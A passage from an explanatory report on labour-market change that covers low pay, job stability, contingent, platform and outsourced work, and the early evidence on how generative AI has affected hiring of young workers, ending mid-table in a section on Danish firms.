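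After allowing for occupations' broad group, changes in expertise account for only about 4 per cent of the differences in their pay growth. The data also can't clearly separate higher pay for the same workers from a change in who does the job. The effect is therefore modest across most occupations, and the clerks are an unusually clear example of it.

### Low pay since 1979

Counts of jobs by occupation don't show changes in pay within each occupation, so measuring low-paid work also requires wage data. The table shows American hourly pay in 2025 dollars, using data from the Economic Policy Institute. A tenth of workers earn less than the 10th percentile, half earn less than the median and a tenth earn more than the 90th percentile.

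| Year | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | 10th percentile as a share of median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | $11.30 | $19.70 | $39.30 | 57% |
| 1987 | $9.50 | $20.00 | $42.50 | 47% |
| 1996 | $9.70 | $19.50 | $44.00 | 50% |
| 2007 | $11.30 | $22.20 | $52.00 | 51% |
| 2019 | $12.70 | $24.10 | $60.10 | 53% |
| 2025 | $14.60 | $25.70 | $64.50 | 57% |

Low pay fell sharply in the 1980s and did not stay above its 1979 level until 2015. The Cleveland Fed (2026), a regional branch of the US central bank, also describes real wages in the lower half of the pay distribution as fairly flat from 2001 to the mid-2010s. Since then low pay has risen faster than middle pay, and by 2025 it was almost back to its 1979 level relative to the median. Both had still grown less since 1979 than pay at the 90th percentile.

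International comparisons usually define low pay as less than two-thirds of the median. In the United States that threshold was about $17.10 an hour in 2025, and almost a fifth of workers earned less. The low-paid share can fall without low earners being paid more, because a fall in the median also lowers the threshold.

Oesch and Piccitto's occupation counts suggest that low-paid work grew less in Western Europe than in the United States, but they don't show whether pay in the lowest-ranked jobs there kept up with pay in other jobs.

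Indices of job quality can also mislead when they count a job as good if it pays more than the average. If five jobs pay $10, $12, $18, $20 and $25 an hour, the average is $17 and three of them count as good. If pay for the top job then rises to $45, the average rises to $21 and only that job counts as good, although nobody has taken a pay cut. Other indices combine pay with hours or security, so a temporary job at $30 an hour can rank above or below a permanent one at $18, depending on the weight given to each factor.

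### The recovery of low pay after 2020

Much of the recent improvement in low pay came after the pandemic, when employers struggled to find staff. Autor, Dube and McGrew (2023) found in *The Unexpected Compression* that employers competed more for young workers without a college education, and that the pay gains went mainly to people who changed employers. Pay differences narrowed enough to reverse about a third of the previous four decades' growth in the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. The Economic Policy Institute's figures imply a smaller reversal, about a fifth of the 1979–2019 increase by 2025.

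Low pay rose by 15 per cent between 2019 and 2025, while pay at the 90th percentile rose by 7.4 per cent. Computers became no worse at routine work in those years, so the gains are good evidence that competition between employers can raise low pay even as technology advances. They also support part of Mishel and colleagues' case, though a few years of scarce labour can't show what caused the long rise in inequality that came before.

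Dube's *The Wage Compression that Persisted* finds that most of the compression lasted until at least November 2025. The compression looks even stronger after adjusting for changes in workers' age, education and sex, so it did not arise simply because some low-paid people had left work. Prices may have risen faster for poorer households, but research cited in the Chicago Fed's *Topcoding and Measuring Wage Growth* (2026) found that the bottom 40 per cent of earners still had the fastest real wage growth from 2019 to 2024.

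Real wages have since stopped rising. At the 10th percentile they fell by 0.3 per cent in 2025, while the median rose by 0.8 per cent. The Chicago Fed divided workers into four equal groups by weekly pay and followed the median in each. Real pay in the lowest group was already lower than a year earlier by late 2024, and the same was true of the other three by early 2026. (Average pay in the top group had seemed to grow by as much as 17 per cent in late 2024, but mainly because the official survey had changed how it recorded very high earnings.)

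In December 2026, the economist Kathryn Anne Edwards said in Marketplace's *Wages aren't keeping up with prices. Consumers feel that pressure* (2026) that prices had been rising faster than wages for about six months. Gould reported in *A weakening labor market* that unemployment was still low in November, but that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month and wage growth continued to slow. Low-paid workers had kept most of their relative gains until at least late 2025, but by 2026 their pay, like that of better-paid workers, was losing purchasing power.

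## Whether jobs became less stable

Many people believe that the information age replaced lasting jobs with temporary and freelance ones, a view already common in the 1990s. The Congressional Research Service's *Pension Policy* links the perception that the labour market had become more turbulent to corporate layoffs and to companies' use of workers they did not expect to keep for long.

American data show no general decline in job stability. Workers stay with an employer about as long as they did in the mid-1990s, and the share whose main job is freelance, agency or on-call work is also about the same. But men are less likely than they once were to spend decades with one employer, and companies have moved a lot of cleaning, security and similar work to contractors that pay less.

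### How long people stay with an employer

In January 2026 the median American employee had been with the same employer for 4.1 years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employee Tenure in 2026* (2026). The figure has moved within a narrow range for thirty years:

| January | Median years with current employer |
|---|---|
| 1996 | 3.8 |
| 2000 | 3.5 |
| 2006 | 4.0 |
| 2012 | 4.6 |
| 2018 | 4.2 |
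| 2024 | 3.9 |
| 2026 | 4.1 |

If lasting jobs had been disappearing, median job tenure should have fallen. But the median can rise even when jobs have not become more secure. Suppose ten people at a firm have been there for 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 12 and 20 years, which gives a median of 4. If the firm dismisses the four newest, the median for those who remain is 7. *Employee Tenure (Still) Averages Four Years* (2026) suggests that the 2012 peak arose in a similar way, because people held on to their jobs after the recession.

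Median tenure tends to fall when employers are hiring, since new staff start at zero. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employee Tenure in 2024* (2024) reported a median of 3.9 years, the lowest since 2002, but this followed a period when many people left for better jobs. The rise since then may therefore reflect weaker hiring. The share of employees who had been in their job for a year or less fell from 22.2 per cent in 2024 to 20.6 per cent in 2026.

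The workforce has also aged, and older people have had more time to build up tenure. Among workers aged 55 to 64, the Bureau's median fell slightly, from 10.2 years in 1996 to 9.6 in 2026. Among those aged 25 to 34, it hardly changed, moving from 2.8 to 3.0 years.

Among workers aged 25 and over, the share of men who had been in their job for at least ten years fell from about 38 per cent in 1983 to 31.1 per cent in 2026, while the share of women rose from about 25 per cent to 29.0 per cent. Most of the long-term change is therefore a narrowing of the gap between men and women. Sherwood News' *Been at your job for 10+ years?* argues that decade-long jobs are "dying out", because the overall share fell by about three percentage points in the ten years to 2024, to 30.2 per cent. But that comparison starts soon after the recession, when few people were changing jobs.

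### Fewer brief jobs, and fewer lifelong ones for men

The median shows only the middle of the distribution, so Molloy, Smith and Wozniak looked at both ends in *Changing Stability in U.S. Employment Relationships* (2024). They found that the share of workers who had been with their employer for less than a year had fallen since the mid-1990s. Fewer people were moving from one brief job to another, and those in new jobs felt more secure than before. In a 2022 version of the study, they reported that the decline in short tenure occurred across industries, occupations and types of worker.

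This is the opposite of what the popular account predicts, but it isn't entirely good news. Changing employer is one of the main ways people get a pay rise, and after the pandemic, pay gains among low-paid workers went mostly to those who changed jobs. A worker who stays in a poor job because nobody else is hiring also counts as having a stable job.

Men became much less likely to have spent 20 years or more with one employer. Molloy and colleagues attribute part of the decline to the shrinking of manufacturing and trade unions. Another cause was that more men left or lost a job in mid-career during the 1970s and 1980s.

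Those dates matter because 20-year tenure responds slowly to events. A man who lost his job at 42 in 1985 could not reach 20 years with his next employer until 2005. Statistics for the late 1990s would show one fewer long career, and readers could easily blame the internet for a job loss that happened before most offices had a network. Technology may still have contributed indirectly, since automation was one reason factories employed fewer people.

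Women, by contrast, became more likely to reach 20 years with the same employer in a wide range of industries and occupations, but only if they were married. This suggests that the increase came from changes in women's working lives, probably because more of them stayed in work after having children, rather than from changes in what employers offered. The increase among women and the ageing of the population together slightly raised the overall share of long-serving workers. Long-serving workers were no more worried about losing their jobs than such workers had been four decades earlier.

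Tenure figures cover only employees, so they exclude freelancers. They also don't distinguish between a permanent contract and a six-month contract that has been renewed ten times.

### Temporary, agency and freelance work in the United States

The best American evidence on contracts comes from the Contingent Worker Supplement, a set of questions that the government has occasionally added to its monthly household survey since 1995. The questions identify "contingent" jobs, which workers cannot expect to keep for long because of the nature of the job rather than their own plans. A student who plans to leave a fast-food restaurant in June does not have a contingent job, because the restaurant will hire a replacement.

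Separately, the survey asks whether people work in any of four non-standard arrangements. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contingent jobs and alternative work arrangements* (2024) gives the results as shares of all employed people:

| Main job | 1995 | 2001 | 2005 | 2017 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contingent | 4.9% | 4.0% | 4.1% | 3.8% | 4.3% |
| Freelancers and independent contractors | 6.7% | 6.4% | 7.4% | 6.9% | 7.4% |
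| On-call workers | 1.7% | 1.6% | 1.8% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Temporary agency workers | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Workers supplied by contract firms | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| The four arrangements combined | 9.9% | 9.4% | 10.7% | 10.1% | 10.2% |

*A job can be both contingent and in one of the four arrangements.*

Over 28 years in which computers reached nearly every workplace, the combined share rose by 0.3 percentage points and the contingent share fell by 0.6. Small differences between years mean little, partly because the 2023 survey took place in July, when there may be more seasonal work than in February or May. But a large shift to precarious work would very likely show up in these figures.

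The jobs least likely to last are also mostly old kinds of work. In 2023, 17.9 per cent of jobs in farming, fishing and forestry and 7.4 per cent of those in construction and extraction were contingent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contingent and Alternative Employment Arrangements* (2024). The share was 5.3 per cent in computing and mathematical occupations, not far above average, and 1.9 per cent among managers.

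The popular account is on firmer ground about the quality of these jobs than about their number:

| Main job, July 2023 | Median weekly pay, full-time | Health insurance from employer | Prefer this arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | $1,132 | 54% | |
| On-call | $1,125 | 38% | 41% |
| Contract firm | $1,014 | 40% | |
| Freelance or independent contractor | $949 | | 80% |
| Temporary agency | $818 | 17% | 48% |

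Some of the pay gap comes from the industries people work in. Agency workers, for example, are often in warehouses and factories, where pay is lower anyway. The gap in health insurance is harder to dismiss, since 39 per cent of agency workers had no cover from any source. Freelancers are the largest group by far, and only 8 per cent of them wanted a traditional job, so it would be wrong to count them all as people who couldn't find one.

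Temporary agencies have recently been hiring again. Yosif (2026), who works for the agencies' trade association, argues in *American Staffing Association chief economist* that the future of work is temporary, and notes that temporary help added more jobs in 2026 than all but one of more than 300 industries. One good year is weak evidence for so broad a claim, because the industry employed 0.6 per cent of workers in 2023 and companies often take on temporary staff when they are unsure about the economy.

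The survey has important gaps. It covers only main jobs and depends on people knowing their own employment status, according to *Contingent Worker Supplement (CWS)*, a guide to the data. But the 2023 round added questions about second jobs and found that 1.9 million people freelanced on the side. Agency workers are probably undercounted too, because some name the company where they work instead of the agency that pays them. Employers' payroll records from the same period show roughly three times as many temporary agency jobs.

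### The surge in non-standard work that mostly disappeared

For several years the best-known evidence that jobs had become precarious came from a single survey. The US government did not run its survey supplement on non-standard work between 2005 and 2017, so the economists Katz and Krueger ran their own version in late 2015, using an online panel managed by the research organisation RAND. *The Rise and Nature of Alternative Work Arrangements in the United States* (2016) reported a "significant rise" in such work, from 10.7 per cent of workers in 2005 to 15.8 per cent in 2015.

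The government's survey of 2017 then found 10.1 per cent. When Katz and Krueger (2019), in *Understanding Trends in Alternative Work Arrangements in the United States*, went back to find out why, they concluded that the true increase up to 2015 was probably one or two percentage points instead of five. The next table shows how much the answer depended on corrections to the sample. (The official figures differ slightly from the published ones because Katz and Krueger used a broader definition of contract work and left out people under 18.)

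| Source | Share of workers in non-standard work |
|---|---|
| Official survey, 2005 | 10.8% |
| RAND panel, 2015, raw answers | 20.5% |
| RAND panel, adjusted for demographics and self-employment | 15.8% |
| RAND panel, also adjusted for people with several jobs | 13.7% |
| Official survey, 2017 | 10.5% |

The panel had too many people with more than one job. After the first adjustment, they still made up 13.1 per cent of it, compared with 5.2 per cent in the official monthly survey. This can inflate the estimated share of freelancers even if every respondent answers truthfully. In an invented example, 40 per cent of people with several jobs are freelancers in their main one, compared with 10 per cent of everyone else. If 5 per cent of workers have several jobs, the true freelance share is 11.5 per cent. If 13 per cent of the sample have several jobs, the estimated share is 13.9 per cent.

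Correcting for this removed 2.1 of the 5.3 percentage points that separated the panel from the 2017 survey. Much of the remaining gap was among people aged 55 to 75. In that group, the share in non-standard work was still 21.5 per cent in the panel, compared with 14.4 per cent in the official survey. Katz and Krueger suspect that online panels are particularly unrepresentative of older Americans.

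Everyone in the panel also answered for themselves, whereas about half of the answers in the official survey come from another member of the household. A woman may know that her husband works on a building site without knowing whether he is an employee or a contractor. In addition, unemployment was higher in 2015 than in 2017, and people may be more likely to freelance when regular jobs are scarce. The panel had 2,194 respondents, compared with about 46,000 in the official survey, so chance had a larger effect on its results.

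*The Rise and Nature of Alternative Work Arrangements in the United States* (2019), the published version of the original study, is more cautious than the draft. In it, Katz and Krueger write that the share rose to "possibly as high" as the earlier figure. By then the 5-point increase was already part of the public debate about the gig economy.

Even after their revision, Katz and Krueger think that the official figures contain some errors, because people find it hard to describe their own work status. They think these errors probably grow when working arrangements are changing. After allowing for unemployment, they still find an upward trend in the official data, of about 1 per cent of the workforce between 2000 and 2017. The surge came mostly from how the survey chose its respondents, but there was probably a small rise.

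### Temporary contracts in Europe

Temporary work grew more in Europe than in the United States, at least at first. According to Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, about 12 per cent of employees in the 15 countries then in the EU had temporary contracts in the mid-1990s. By 2007 the share was 14 to 15 per cent. Across the present EU it stayed close to that level for most of the 2010s and has since fallen.

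The differences between countries are much larger than the changes over time. In the mid-2000s about a third of Spanish employees had temporary contracts, compared with about 6 per cent in Britain, although British offices had at least as many computers. Labour law explains the gap much better than computer use does. Spain made temporary contracts easy to use in 1984 but kept permanent staff expensive to dismiss, which gave employers a strong reason to hire temporarily. British employers could dismiss permanent staff cheaply, so they had less need of temporary contracts.

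Spain restricted temporary contracts at the end of 2021, and within about three years the share of employees on them fell from around a quarter to around a sixth. No technology changed enough in that time to explain the fall. However, some of the fall is only a change of label. Many seasonal workers now have permanent contracts that let the employer send them home for part of the year, so a hotel cleaner in Mallorca may still have no work in January but now count as a permanent employee.

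Involuntary part-time work has tracked the state of the economy more closely than the spread of technology. In the mid-2010s, after two recessions, about three in ten part-time workers in the EU said they worked part-time because they couldn't find a full-time job. That share has since fallen considerably, even though software kept spreading.

Temporary work in Europe is also concentrated among people who have just started a job, many of them young. The overall share of workers on temporary contracts can understate how insecure work has become for new entrants, because older workers hired decades ago keep their permanent contracts. This share also doesn't show how many temporary workers later get a permanent job.

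### Platform work in tax records

Digital platforms such as Uber are the clearest case of information technology creating a new and less secure kind of work. Household surveys measure this work poorly. In 2017 a US household survey added two questions about jobs found through an app or website, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics concluded that more than two-thirds of the people who answered yes had misunderstood the questions. After it corrected the answers, about 1 per cent of workers had done such work in the week of the survey.

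A one-week window also misses people who drive only occasionally. Kaplan, Walker and Narine (2026), in *Report on Cognitive Testing for the 2026 Contingent Worker Supplement*, tested questions that cover four weeks instead. In their online trial, 213 people had done app-based work in the previous week and another 30 had done some earlier in the four weeks, so the longer window added about 14 per cent. The trial recruited people who did gig or freelance work, so it can't show how common such work is in the population.

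Tax records don't depend on workers understanding survey questions, because platforms and clients report many of their payments to the authorities. At first these records seemed to contradict the surveys. Katz and Krueger report that the number of tax returns with income from an unincorporated business rose from 12.9 to 16.6 per cent of employment between 2000 and 2016. Over the same period, the share of workers who described themselves in surveys as self-employed in an unincorporated business fell from 7.5 to 6.3 per cent.

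The size of the payments explains most of the contradiction. The rise in self-employment in tax records came from people who earned small amounts on top of other income, such as a nurse who drives for Uber on Saturdays. She appears in the tax data as self-employed but tells the survey, correctly, that her main job is nursing. Collins, Garin and colleagues (2019), in *Is Gig Work Replacing Traditional Employment?*, found that online platforms accounted for almost all of the growth in independent work in tax records after 2013, and found no sign that this work was replacing regular jobs.

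Platform work grew quickly in the pandemic, when many people began delivering food. *The Evolution of Platform Gig Work, 2012–2023*, by Garin, Jackson, Koustas and Miller, tracks this work in tax records. An earlier version, which covered the years to 2021, counted about five million platform workers in that final year, or roughly 3 per cent of the number of people in work.

Estimates of the "gig economy" differ so much because they measure different things:

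| What the estimate counts | Americans |
|---|---|
| Any gig work, according to private surveys, 2025 | at least 42 million |
| Main job in one of the four non-standard arrangements, 2023 | 16.5 million |
| Any platform work during a year, 2021 | about 5 million |
| Any platform work during one week, 2017 | about 1.5 million |

The first figure comes from *How many gig workers are there?*, which also estimates that fewer than half of gig workers rely on gig work for their main income. The 42 million may include both someone who was once paid for a few hours of babysitting and someone who drives a taxi sixty hours a week. The smaller group who depend on platforms usually have no guaranteed hours, sick pay or notice, so they have reason to worry about security. But there are far too few of them to have changed the stability of work across the economy.

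Tax data leave out people paid in cash, and platforms do not always have to report very small amounts. A change in the reporting rules can therefore look like a change in the number of workers.

### Lower pay in outsourced jobs

A job can become worse without becoming temporary. Large companies once employed their own cleaners, guards, canteen staff and drivers. Many now buy these services from contractors, whose staff may have permanent contracts and stay for years. This shift therefore barely shows up in statistics on job tenure and contract type.

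Goldschmidt and Schmieder (2017) measured the effect of outsourcing on pay in *The Rise of Domestic Outsourcing and the Evolution of the German Wage Structure*. They searched German social security records for groups of workers who had moved on the same date from one employer to a new business-services firm, while the old employer stayed in business. In most cases, the old employer had handed its cleaning, security, catering or logistics to a contractor, and the workers kept doing the same work.

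Outsourced workers' pay fell by 10 to 15 per cent compared with that of similar workers whose jobs stayed in-house. A cleaner who would have earned €30,000 a year at a car manufacturer would earn €25,500 to €27,000 at the contractor. Because the workers and their tasks were the same before and after outsourcing, a difference in skill can't explain the loss. Goldschmidt and Schmieder conclude that large, profitable companies had been paying cleaners more than the going rate, and that outsourcing let them stop. Goldschmidt and Schmieder also estimate that the outsourcing of cleaning, security and logistics accounts for about 9 per cent of the growth in German wage inequality since the 1980s.

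American estimates vary more. In *Does Outsourcing Reduce Wages in the Low-Wage Service Occupations?* (2010), Dube and Kaplan compared cleaners and guards employed by contractors with those employed directly. Cleaners at contractors earned 4 to 7 per cent less and guards 8 to 24 per cent less, and both groups were less likely to have health insurance. The pay estimates vary because they depend on how the comparison adjusts for differences between the workers, a problem the German study largely avoided.

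The official American survey captures little of this kind of work. It counts people as supplied by a contract firm only if they usually work for one customer, at that customer's premises, so it leaves out a cleaner who does three customers' offices a night. When Katz and Krueger dropped this condition, the 2017 share of contract workers increased from 0.6 to 1.4 per cent, and even that figure depends on workers describing their employer correctly. The flat trend in the official data is good evidence about freelancers and temporary staff, but much weaker evidence about outsourcing.

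### How far computers caused outsourcing

Information technology makes it easier for a company to outsource services. A retailer that hands its deliveries to another company needs to send it orders, track the vans and check the bills, and shared software makes all of this cheaper. Outsourced call centres depend even more on technology, because an outside agent has to see the customer's account during the call.

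The best evidence that this made a difference comes from France, where broadband reached different areas at different times during the 2000s. Bergeaud, Malgouyres and colleagues (2021) found in *Technological Change and Domestic Outsourcing* that once firms had broadband, they moved more of their non-core work to specialist contractors. This included low-skilled work, such as cleaning, and high-skilled work, such as IT support. There were signs that the change raised pay for high-skilled workers and lowered it for low-skilled workers. As with Norwegian broadband, the gradual roll-out makes it unlikely that the firms' own circumstances explain the result.

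Cheaper communication makes outsourcing possible, but companies also need a reason to do it, and lower pay is an obvious one. In Germany, cleaners employed by a car manufacturer could benefit from the wages that the metalworkers' union had negotiated for the whole factory, but those employed by a cleaning contractor could not. The saving from outsourcing came from rules about which workers each agreement covered, and it would have existed without computers. A law that required contractors to match the pay of in-house staff would remove much of the incentive to outsource.

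Information technology probably helped employers to outsource, but the evidence does not show that it caused the whole pay loss. No study has measured how much of the loss came from each of technology, weaker unions and employers' strategy. The American estimates also rely on data from the 1980s and 1990s, which suggests that much of this outsourcing came before broadband.

### Working hours at short notice

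Software may also have made hours less predictable in ordinary jobs. Shops and restaurants use scheduling programs to forecast customer numbers and assign just enough staff, sometimes only days ahead. A permanent employee with five years' tenure can then work 35 hours one week and 18 the next, which none of the measures above would count as instability.

Schneider and Harknett surveyed hourly workers at large American retail and food companies for *Consequences of Routine Work-Schedule Instability for Worker Health and Well-Being* (2019). Most had less than two weeks' notice of their shifts, and those with unstable schedules slept worse and were more distressed. The survey began only in the mid-2010s, and no comparable series exists from before scheduling software, so nobody knows how much less predictable hours have become.

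An experiment at the clothing chain Gap suggests that scheduling software is not the main problem. In *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales*, Williams, Lambert and colleagues (2018) randomly chose some stores in Chicago and San Francisco to give their staff steadier hours. Sales in those stores rose by about 7 per cent. Much of the instability came from head office changing promotions and deliveries at the last minute, rather than from unpredictable customers. Managers could have used the same software that let them cut shifts at short notice to publish schedules two weeks earlier.

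## Employment and hiring since generative AI arrived

Generative AI is software that produces text, code or images from plain-language instructions. It reached the general public in November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Employment records since then show no large overall job losses in the United States, Denmark or France. But employers have hired fewer young people into the occupations whose tasks AI does best, and economists disagree about how much of that decline AI caused.

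### How researchers score exposure to AI

Studies of how earlier computers affected jobs scored occupations by how much of their work was routine. That measure doesn't work for generative AI, which can do many tasks that nobody has spelled out as rules, such as drafting a letter. Economists now use AI exposure scores, which measure how many of an occupation's tasks current AI models could do or how much people already use AI for them.

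Eloundou and colleagues published the most widely used scores in 2024. They had people and the language model GPT-4 rate every task listed for each occupation in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. A task counts fully if a language model alone could halve the time it takes, and counts as half if that would require extra software built around the model. If a model alone could halve the time for eight of a clerk's 20 tasks, and a model with extra software could do so for another six, the clerk's score is (8 + 0.5 × 6) / 20, or 0.55.

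A high exposure score doesn't show whether AI will replace people in an occupation or help them. Other scores measure actual use. For example, the AI company Anthropic publishes an index of the tasks people bring to its model Claude. Several clerical occupations rank high on what AI could do but low on how much people use it, according to Brookings, a Washington think tank. Estimates of the share of jobs exposed to AI range from 5 to 60 per cent, according to DG Trésor, the economics department of the French finance ministry.

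### Comparing occupations or comparing firms

Researchers can compare exposed occupations with less exposed ones, or firms that adopted AI with firms that did not. The two comparisons can give very different answers. Take two invented firms that each start with 100 clerks, whose work is highly exposed, and 100 cleaners, whose work is not:

| | Change in clerks | Change in cleaners |
|---|---|---|
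| Firm that adopts AI | −8 | +2 |
| Firm that does not | −6 | +2 |

Across both firms, the number of clerks fell by 7 per cent and the number of cleaners rose by 2 per cent, a difference of nine percentage points. But the change in the number of clerks differed by only two points between the two firms.

If each firm had lost six clerks because of high interest rates, the smaller figure would be the better estimate of AI's effect. But the second firm may have stopped hiring clerks because it planned to buy AI next year, or because it was losing customers to the first. In either case, AI would have caused the second firm's job losses too, and comparing the firms would leave them out of the estimate.

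### Young workers in American payroll records

The best-known comparison of occupations is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first published in 2025 and updated in August 2026. It uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations into five groups by Eloundou and colleagues' score.

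Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. They conclude that AI has not caused widespread job losses. (National employment grew more slowly than this, partly because the sample includes only firms that survived.)

The picture is different for workers aged 22 to 25. The table scales their numbers so that each group starts at 1,000.

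| Workers aged 22–25 | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In the two most exposed fifths of occupations | 1,000 | 890 |
| In the three least exposed fifths | 1,000 | 1,100 |

If the exposed group had kept pace with the less exposed group, it would also have reached 1,100. It is 19 per cent below that, compared with 15 per cent in July 2025. Only about half of the 210-job gap comes from a fall in employment, and the rest is growth that only the less exposed occupations had, so the 19 per cent is not a share of jobs lost. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the exposed occupations grew by about 10 per cent.

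The measure can also count the same person twice. Suppose both groups start at 1,000 workers, and 50 graduates who would have taken exposed jobs take less exposed ones instead. The first group falls to 950 and the second rises to 1,050, a gap of almost 10 per cent, although the same number of people are in work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how many workers switched between groups, but that finding would miss a graduate who went straight into a warehouse job because no office would hire her. Such moves cannot explain all of the measured gap, because total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by about 2 per cent while employment in every older age group grew.

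Employers reduced the number of young workers mainly by hiring fewer of them. Hiring slowed after 2022 at all ages and levels of exposure to AI, but among young workers it slowed more in exposed occupations than in others. Young workers also became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and this likelihood fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed. For example, an accountancy firm might take on six trainees a year instead of ten without dismissing anyone.

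Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether the type of AI use mattered. They used Anthropic's index, which separates conversations in which people hand a task over to Claude from those in which they work on it with Claude. Young workers' employment grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations where handing tasks over was one standard deviation more common. This effect shrank steadily with age. Collaborative use had no clear effect on young workers' employment but was associated with slightly faster employment growth among workers over 40. These results resemble the earlier finding that automation patents reduced employment in an occupation while augmentation patents raised it. The evidence is weaker, because the index covers only one company's users and relies on Claude to classify their conversations.

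Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at applying knowledge from textbooks, which is most of what new graduates have to offer, and less good at applying what people learn on the job. Young workers' employment did grow more slowly in occupations that rely on textbook knowledge. But the link is not statistically significant after adjusting for how many workers in each occupation have degrees, so it may reflect something else about graduate jobs.

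### How much of the gap survives adjustment

Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways besides AI. Their workers are more likely to have degrees and to work from home, for example. The next table shows how the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for such differences. (It uses firms they could follow from 2018, and compares only the top and bottom fifths, so the figures differ slightly from the 19 per cent.)

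| Adjusted for | Gap for workers aged 22–25, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Working from home | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

*In the last two rows, the 95 per cent margin of error includes zero.*

Adjusting for education halves the gap. This may be because the pandemic disrupted young people's studies and made recent graduates less attractive to employers. Or AI may be best at graduate work, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as the two ends of a range. They also found a gap among young workers in occupations where few people have degrees, and disruption to university courses would not explain that gap.

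The gap is also much smaller in national data. The American Community Survey allows a comparison up to 2024:

| Gap between most and least exposed fifths, ages 22–25, 2022–24 | ADP payrolls | National survey |
|---|---|---|
| All industries | −13.2 points | −2.2 points |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 points | −21.3 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 points | +24.5 points |

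The two sources match closely for offices and banks, but not for schools, hospitals and government. This may be because public services and hospitals outside the ADP sample hired young people for exposed jobs while other employers cut back. However, the Census Bureau also changed how it weights its 2024 survey to account for immigration. Without the weights, the national gap for all industries roughly doubles, to 4.7 points, still far below the ADP figure.

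Applying the 19 per cent to all young Americans would therefore be a mistake. The payroll records are good evidence that large employers of office workers have hired fewer young people, but weak evidence of the effect's size nationally. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add in their summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, that estimates adjusting for each firm's overall hiring had become more sensitive to technical choices. They describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused.

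### Interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom

The main rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring is higher interest rates. The US central bank began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates make it more expensive for firms to expand, and when firms stop expanding, they stop hiring junior workers first.

Job advertisements support this explanation. According to Brookings, Iscenko and Curto Millet found that advertisements fell more for occupations exposed to AI, but that this larger fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. They think rising interest rates fit the timing better than AI does. Frank and colleagues found similar results in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*. SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, also points out in its review *What is really happening to jobs?* that the AI models of 2022 were too limited to replace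 many people.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that occupations exposed to AI are, if anything, less sensitive to interest rates than others. Construction, for instance, depends heavily on borrowing but has little exposure to AI. Adjusting for this sensitivity barely changes their estimate, and the gap kept widening after rates stopped rising and then fell. However, their measure of sensitivity comes from periods before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss the effect of the 2022 rate increases on software firms and consultancies.

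Employers may also have hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30 points. The fall had reversed the earlier rise by November 2022. If over-hiring were the whole explanation, the decline should have stopped there, but it continued for about another 17 points.

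A third possibility is that remote work made juniors less valuable, because they learn less when they work away from experienced colleagues. Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring was much weaker once they controlled for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could with payroll records and found the link remained. They attributed the disagreement mainly to the data, since Lambert and Schindler had used online professional profiles and job advertisements.

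SIEPR suggests that timing may reconcile some of these findings. In payroll estimates with more adjustments, young workers' employment does not fall noticeably until 2024, when AI models were much better and more firms used them. Interest rates and the end of the boom could therefore explain much of the early decline in hiring, and AI could explain more of the later decline. The data are also consistent with other explanations, including a lasting change in how firms train graduates since the pandemic.

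More recent data on job advertisements provide little support for a general decline. SIEPR cites a Federal Reserve study that found no sign that firms advertised fewer jobs after adopting AI. It also cites figures from the job site Indeed showing that advertisements for software developers grew faster than others in the year to mid-2026. But advertisements have become a less reliable guide to hiring because AI makes them easier to write. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that employers who use it post more jobs that they are less intent on filling.

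Results for all ages also depend on the period. A European Central Bank analysis, reproduced in Pension Policy International's *AI and the US labour market*, found that American employment in the jobs AI could most easily replace, such as economist and graphic designer, fell by more than 4 per cent between 2019 and 2025. Employment in low-risk jobs, such as electrician and high school teacher, rose by 13 per cent. These figures look worse than those from ADP, but they start three years before ChatGPT and use a different score. Unemployment, however, rose slightly less among workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations (0.77 percentage points) than in the least exposed fifth (0.85 points) between 2022 and 2026, according to SIEPR.

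### Danish firms that adopted AI early

Denmark has unusually good records for comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't. Its statistics office has asked firms about AI every year since 2022, and a separate register contains every wage payment in the country. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a study done at the Danish central bank, combines the two sources to compare firms that first used AI in 2023 with firms in the same industry that reported no use.

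The adopters were larger and had more staff in exposed occupations, so their employment might have developed differently anyway. The economists therefore estimated the path each firm was on in 2021–22, extended it, and measured how far the firm later fell below it:

Gap = adopters' shortfall from their own path − non-adopters' shortfall from theirs

By late 2025 the gap was 11 per cent. This doesn't mean that adopters cut 11 per cent of their jobs, as two invented firms show:

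| | Staff, January 2023 | Expected, late 2025 | Actual, late 2025 | Shortfall |
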